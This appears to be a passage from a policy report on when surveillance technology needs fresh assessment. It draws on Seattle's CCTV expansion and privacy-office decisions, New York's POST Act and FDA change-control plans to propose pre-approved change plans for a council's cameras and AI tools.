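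However, the second assessment was less thorough than the first. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025) explains that a material update does not have to go through the full original process. The city notified the working group but did not require it to write another assessment of privacy and civil liberties. The transport department had 362 traffic cameras and the police had about 60, so the lighter process applied to the much larger change.

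The same document lists every material update the council had approved by then. The list includes the police reports on cameras and crime centre software, but not the transport department's report on its traffic cameras, so a resident who wanted to know what the traffic cameras were for might look in the wrong place.

### An outside review after the vote

On 19 March 2026, Seattle Mayor Katie Wilson announced a pause in the expansion of the city's CCTV programme, which the council had approved under the previous mayor (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026). She left the existing cameras on and asked the Policing Project for an outside review of privacy and data handling, which the ordinance did not require. Two councillors welcomed the review but urged the city to finish it quickly, according to The Seattle Medium's *Wilson Pauses CCTV Expansion, Orders Audit As Councilmembers Urge Quick Review*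 (2026).

The stadium cameras went on for the World Cup and off again in July. KUOW's *Seattle Mayor Katie Wilson turns off Stadium District cameras* (2026) reports that opponents wanted the city to take them down, arguing that officials could switch them on again just as easily.

The Policing Project published the reviewers' 19 recommendations on 9 November. The reviewers did not say whether the city should expand the system, but said it should adopt their safeguards if it continued. Wilson approved the expansion the next day. KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026) reports that the city would then spend several months working through the recommendations, including how long police can keep video and who can see it. The review came before the new cameras went live in two of the three neighbourhoods, which is better than the French record, but the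 city decided to go ahead before it had settled the rules.

Waiting may deprive police of evidence that the cameras would have recorded. Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera 'pause' as unjustified* (2026) credits the crime centre with helping to solve at least 561 violent crime cases by the end of February 2026. The reviewers found, however, that police statistics on homicides counted a case as supported if an analyst took any action, such as checking one camera. If the figure of 561 uses the same definition, it does not show how many cases would have gone unsolved without the analysts.

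One of the reviewers' recommendations was that police get a warrant before going back through footage to follow a person's past movements. Barnett (2026), in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle The Safest*, reports that Wilson left this out, saying that police did not use the system to track people after the fact. The police spokesman mentioned earlier said the same. But according to Barnett's account of the review, crime centre staff do go back through footage to follow suspects.

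If the reviewers are right, the police are already using the capability without the safeguard. By Wilson's account, the capability is dormant, and the city has declined to restrict it because nobody uses it. In that case, a warrant rule would barely affect police work today, and it would already be in place if better software made tracking easy. A log of the purpose of every search could help settle who is right.

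### What Seattle's officials count as minor

By September 2025, the council had approved five material updates, covering an infrared helicopter camera, number-plate readers, tracking devices, the police cameras and the crime centre software. The trigger worked as intended for the plate readers. The council approved the update in June 2024, before the police finished extending the readers to 360 vehicles that October.

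These updates also give a rough rate of change. Three of the 28 technologies (about 11 per cent) on the city's original list had a material update, as did both systems the council approved in October 2024. This rate includes updates that add no new function, such as extending plate readers to more cars, so it doesn't measure how often functions are switched on. It also leaves out any change that a department didn't declare.

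Most proposed changes never reach the council. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers the 104 technologies and projects that the city's privacy office reviewed from April to June 2026. Only one, a set of drones for the fire department, needed a new impact report. The office required it even though the department had said that the drones would not record video or identify individuals. The rule worked here too, although the case concerned new equipment.

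The privacy office decided that 11 police requests fell under existing impact reports and were not material changes. Many of these decisions look sensible, including those on special laptops for examining digital evidence, a replacement for existing GPS trackers and an additional bomb-disposal robot.

Other decisions are more debatable. The police wanted to replace detectives' hidden microphones with a device that also has a camera. The office relied on one approved report for the sound and another for the pictures. But a hidden device that captures both may reveal more than sound or pictures alone, and two separate reports may not cover the combination. The police also requested software that detects and breaks encryption. They described it as similar to approved tools for extracting data from phones, and the office accepted that the existing report covered it.

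An app that opens Axon's platform on city devices needed no report because the law exempts body-worn cameras. According to the request, the app offered nothing that officers couldn't already do on a desktop computer. Even if that is true, where officers can use a function also matters. In France, putting an existing face-matching function on phones let officers use it in the street. The exemption also means that a new function on a body-worn camera does not trigger an impact report under this law, however intrusive it is.

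The privacy office is part of the city but not of the police department, so the police do not decide these cases alone. The office publishes its reasons, and the council can overrule a finding that something is not surveillance technology. The process is weaker in how reviews start, because staff must request one before they acquire new, non-standard technology. When a provider adds a function to software the city already has, there is no acquisition, so staff might not request a review.

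### Four ways a trigger fails

The cases in earlier sections and in Seattle give an example of each common failure.

| Failure | Documented instance | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The update is automatic | BriefCam's facial recognition in France | Comparing each new version with the last |
| Nobody records the activation | Flock's nationwide search setting in Mountain View | An alert to the police department when a setting changes |
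| The deployer decides that the change is minor | Seattle police's reading of "serious and violent" crimes | A definition that only the council can change |
| The review comes afterwards | Seattle's expansion before the planned evaluation | A ban on expansion until the evaluation is public |

In the third case, Seattle's police department widened its use of the crime centre through its reading of an official policy. Nobody installed or switched on anything, so an assessor reviewing software versions would find no change. The policy allows use for "serious and violent" crimes, but Barnett reports that the reviewers found the department reads this to include "misdemeanors of all kinds", the less serious class of offence in US law. The council had asked for a study before police used the cameras against problems such as street racing, yet the department could cover many minor offences just by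 reading its own policy broadly.

New York City relies even more on the police department's judgement. Its 2020 Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology. If they enhance a technology or use it in a way they haven't disclosed, they must publish an addendum but do not need the council's approval. In 2022, the city's inspector general for the police criticised the department for grouping different technologies under one policy. In 2023, when the police brought back a four-legged robot nicknamed Digidog, they added it to an existing policy on "situational awareness cameras". This disclosed the robot to the public, but a policy written for cameras is a poor starting point for assessing a machine that can walk into a building.

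A trigger for reassessment applies less often when the original document is broad. A department with approval for "camera systems" can later add many kinds of camera without a material change, which it could not do if the approval were for "40 fixed cameras that count vehicles and keep no images". An assessor who wants the trigger to work should therefore describe the approved use narrowly, while still describing the system's capabilities broadly.

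### Approving specified changes in advance

US regulation of medical devices allows an approach between assessing every possible function at the start and assessing each change as it arises. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain often. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which the manufacturer submits with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes specified in the plan without another review.

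According to the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled device software, issued in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan contains a description of the planned modifications, a protocol and an impact assessment. The protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the changes might affect one another.

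In an invented example, a program finds possible tumours in scans from two brands of machine. The plan allows the manufacturer to add a third brand if the retrained program finds at least 92 per cent of the tumours in 500 new scans, with no more false alarms than before. If it finds only 90 per cent, the manufacturer cannot release the change under the plan. Adding heart disease detection would need an ordinary review, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

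The advantage is that the manufacturer and the FDA agree on what counts as an acceptable change before anyone is in a hurry to make it, so the manufacturer can't decide afterwards that 90 per cent is close enough. The EU's AI Act has a related provision, described earlier, for changes that a provider plans in its first conformity assessment, but an FDA plan also commits the manufacturer to a particular test for each change.

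### A change plan for a public body

The fictional council could attach a similar plan to the assessment of its traffic cameras.

| Possible change | Treatment | Condition before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the software to count bicycles better at night | Allowed under the plan | It passes a fixed accuracy test at three junctions, and the council publishes the result |
| Read number plates to avoid counting a car twice | Allowed under the plan | The software deletes plates within an hour, an outside tester confirms that staff can't search them, and councillors get 30 days' notice |
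| Give the police live access | Outside the plan | A new assessment and a council vote |
| Match faces against a watchlist | Outside the plan, and locked | A new assessment and a council vote before anyone issues a key |

The council would need a reviewer with enough skill and independence to reject a bad plan. The FDA has specialist staff and legal authority over manufacturers, while a town may have one data protection officer, who works for the council. A national regulator could review the provider's plan once for all its customers, and each council could then add local conditions about junctions, staff and police access.

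The conditions would also have to differ from those for medical devices. A more accurate tumour detector is usually better for patients, but a more accurate face matcher may be worse for people who want to attend a demonstration unobserved. An accuracy test can show that the police are less likely to stop the wrong person, but not whether they should be searching the crowd at all. For surveillance, the plan would need limits on who can search, whom they can search for and how long the data is kept.

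The contract should require the provider to deliver new functions switched off and to describe each one before the update arrives. It should also require a log that staff can't edit, so that someone can check whether conditions such as deleting plates within an hour are met.

A public body's plan should expire, perhaps after two years. Councillors who approve plate reading for traffic counts in 2026 can't know who will run the town in 2031, or what the police will be able to demand by then. Publishing the plan before the vote would let residents object to a listed change while the council can still remove it.

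Someone would also need the power to stop a department that ignores the plan. Under Seattle's 2017 law, if a department breaks the rules, the chief technology officer must order it to stop using the technology or its data. Anyone injured by a serious breach can sue after giving the city 90 days to correct it. The right to sue helps only people who find out that the city has surveilled them, so a council could also let an outside body check the log and suspend a function.

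Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model, because a new version may bring abilities that nobody listed. The plan for the complaints sorter could let the provider replace the model only after repeating the earlier tests on volunteers' letters. If the new version sorted complaints better but was no better at matching writers or inferring illness, the council could accept it under the plan. If it had become good at inferring illness, the council would need a new assessment, even if no staff member had asked it to profile anyone.
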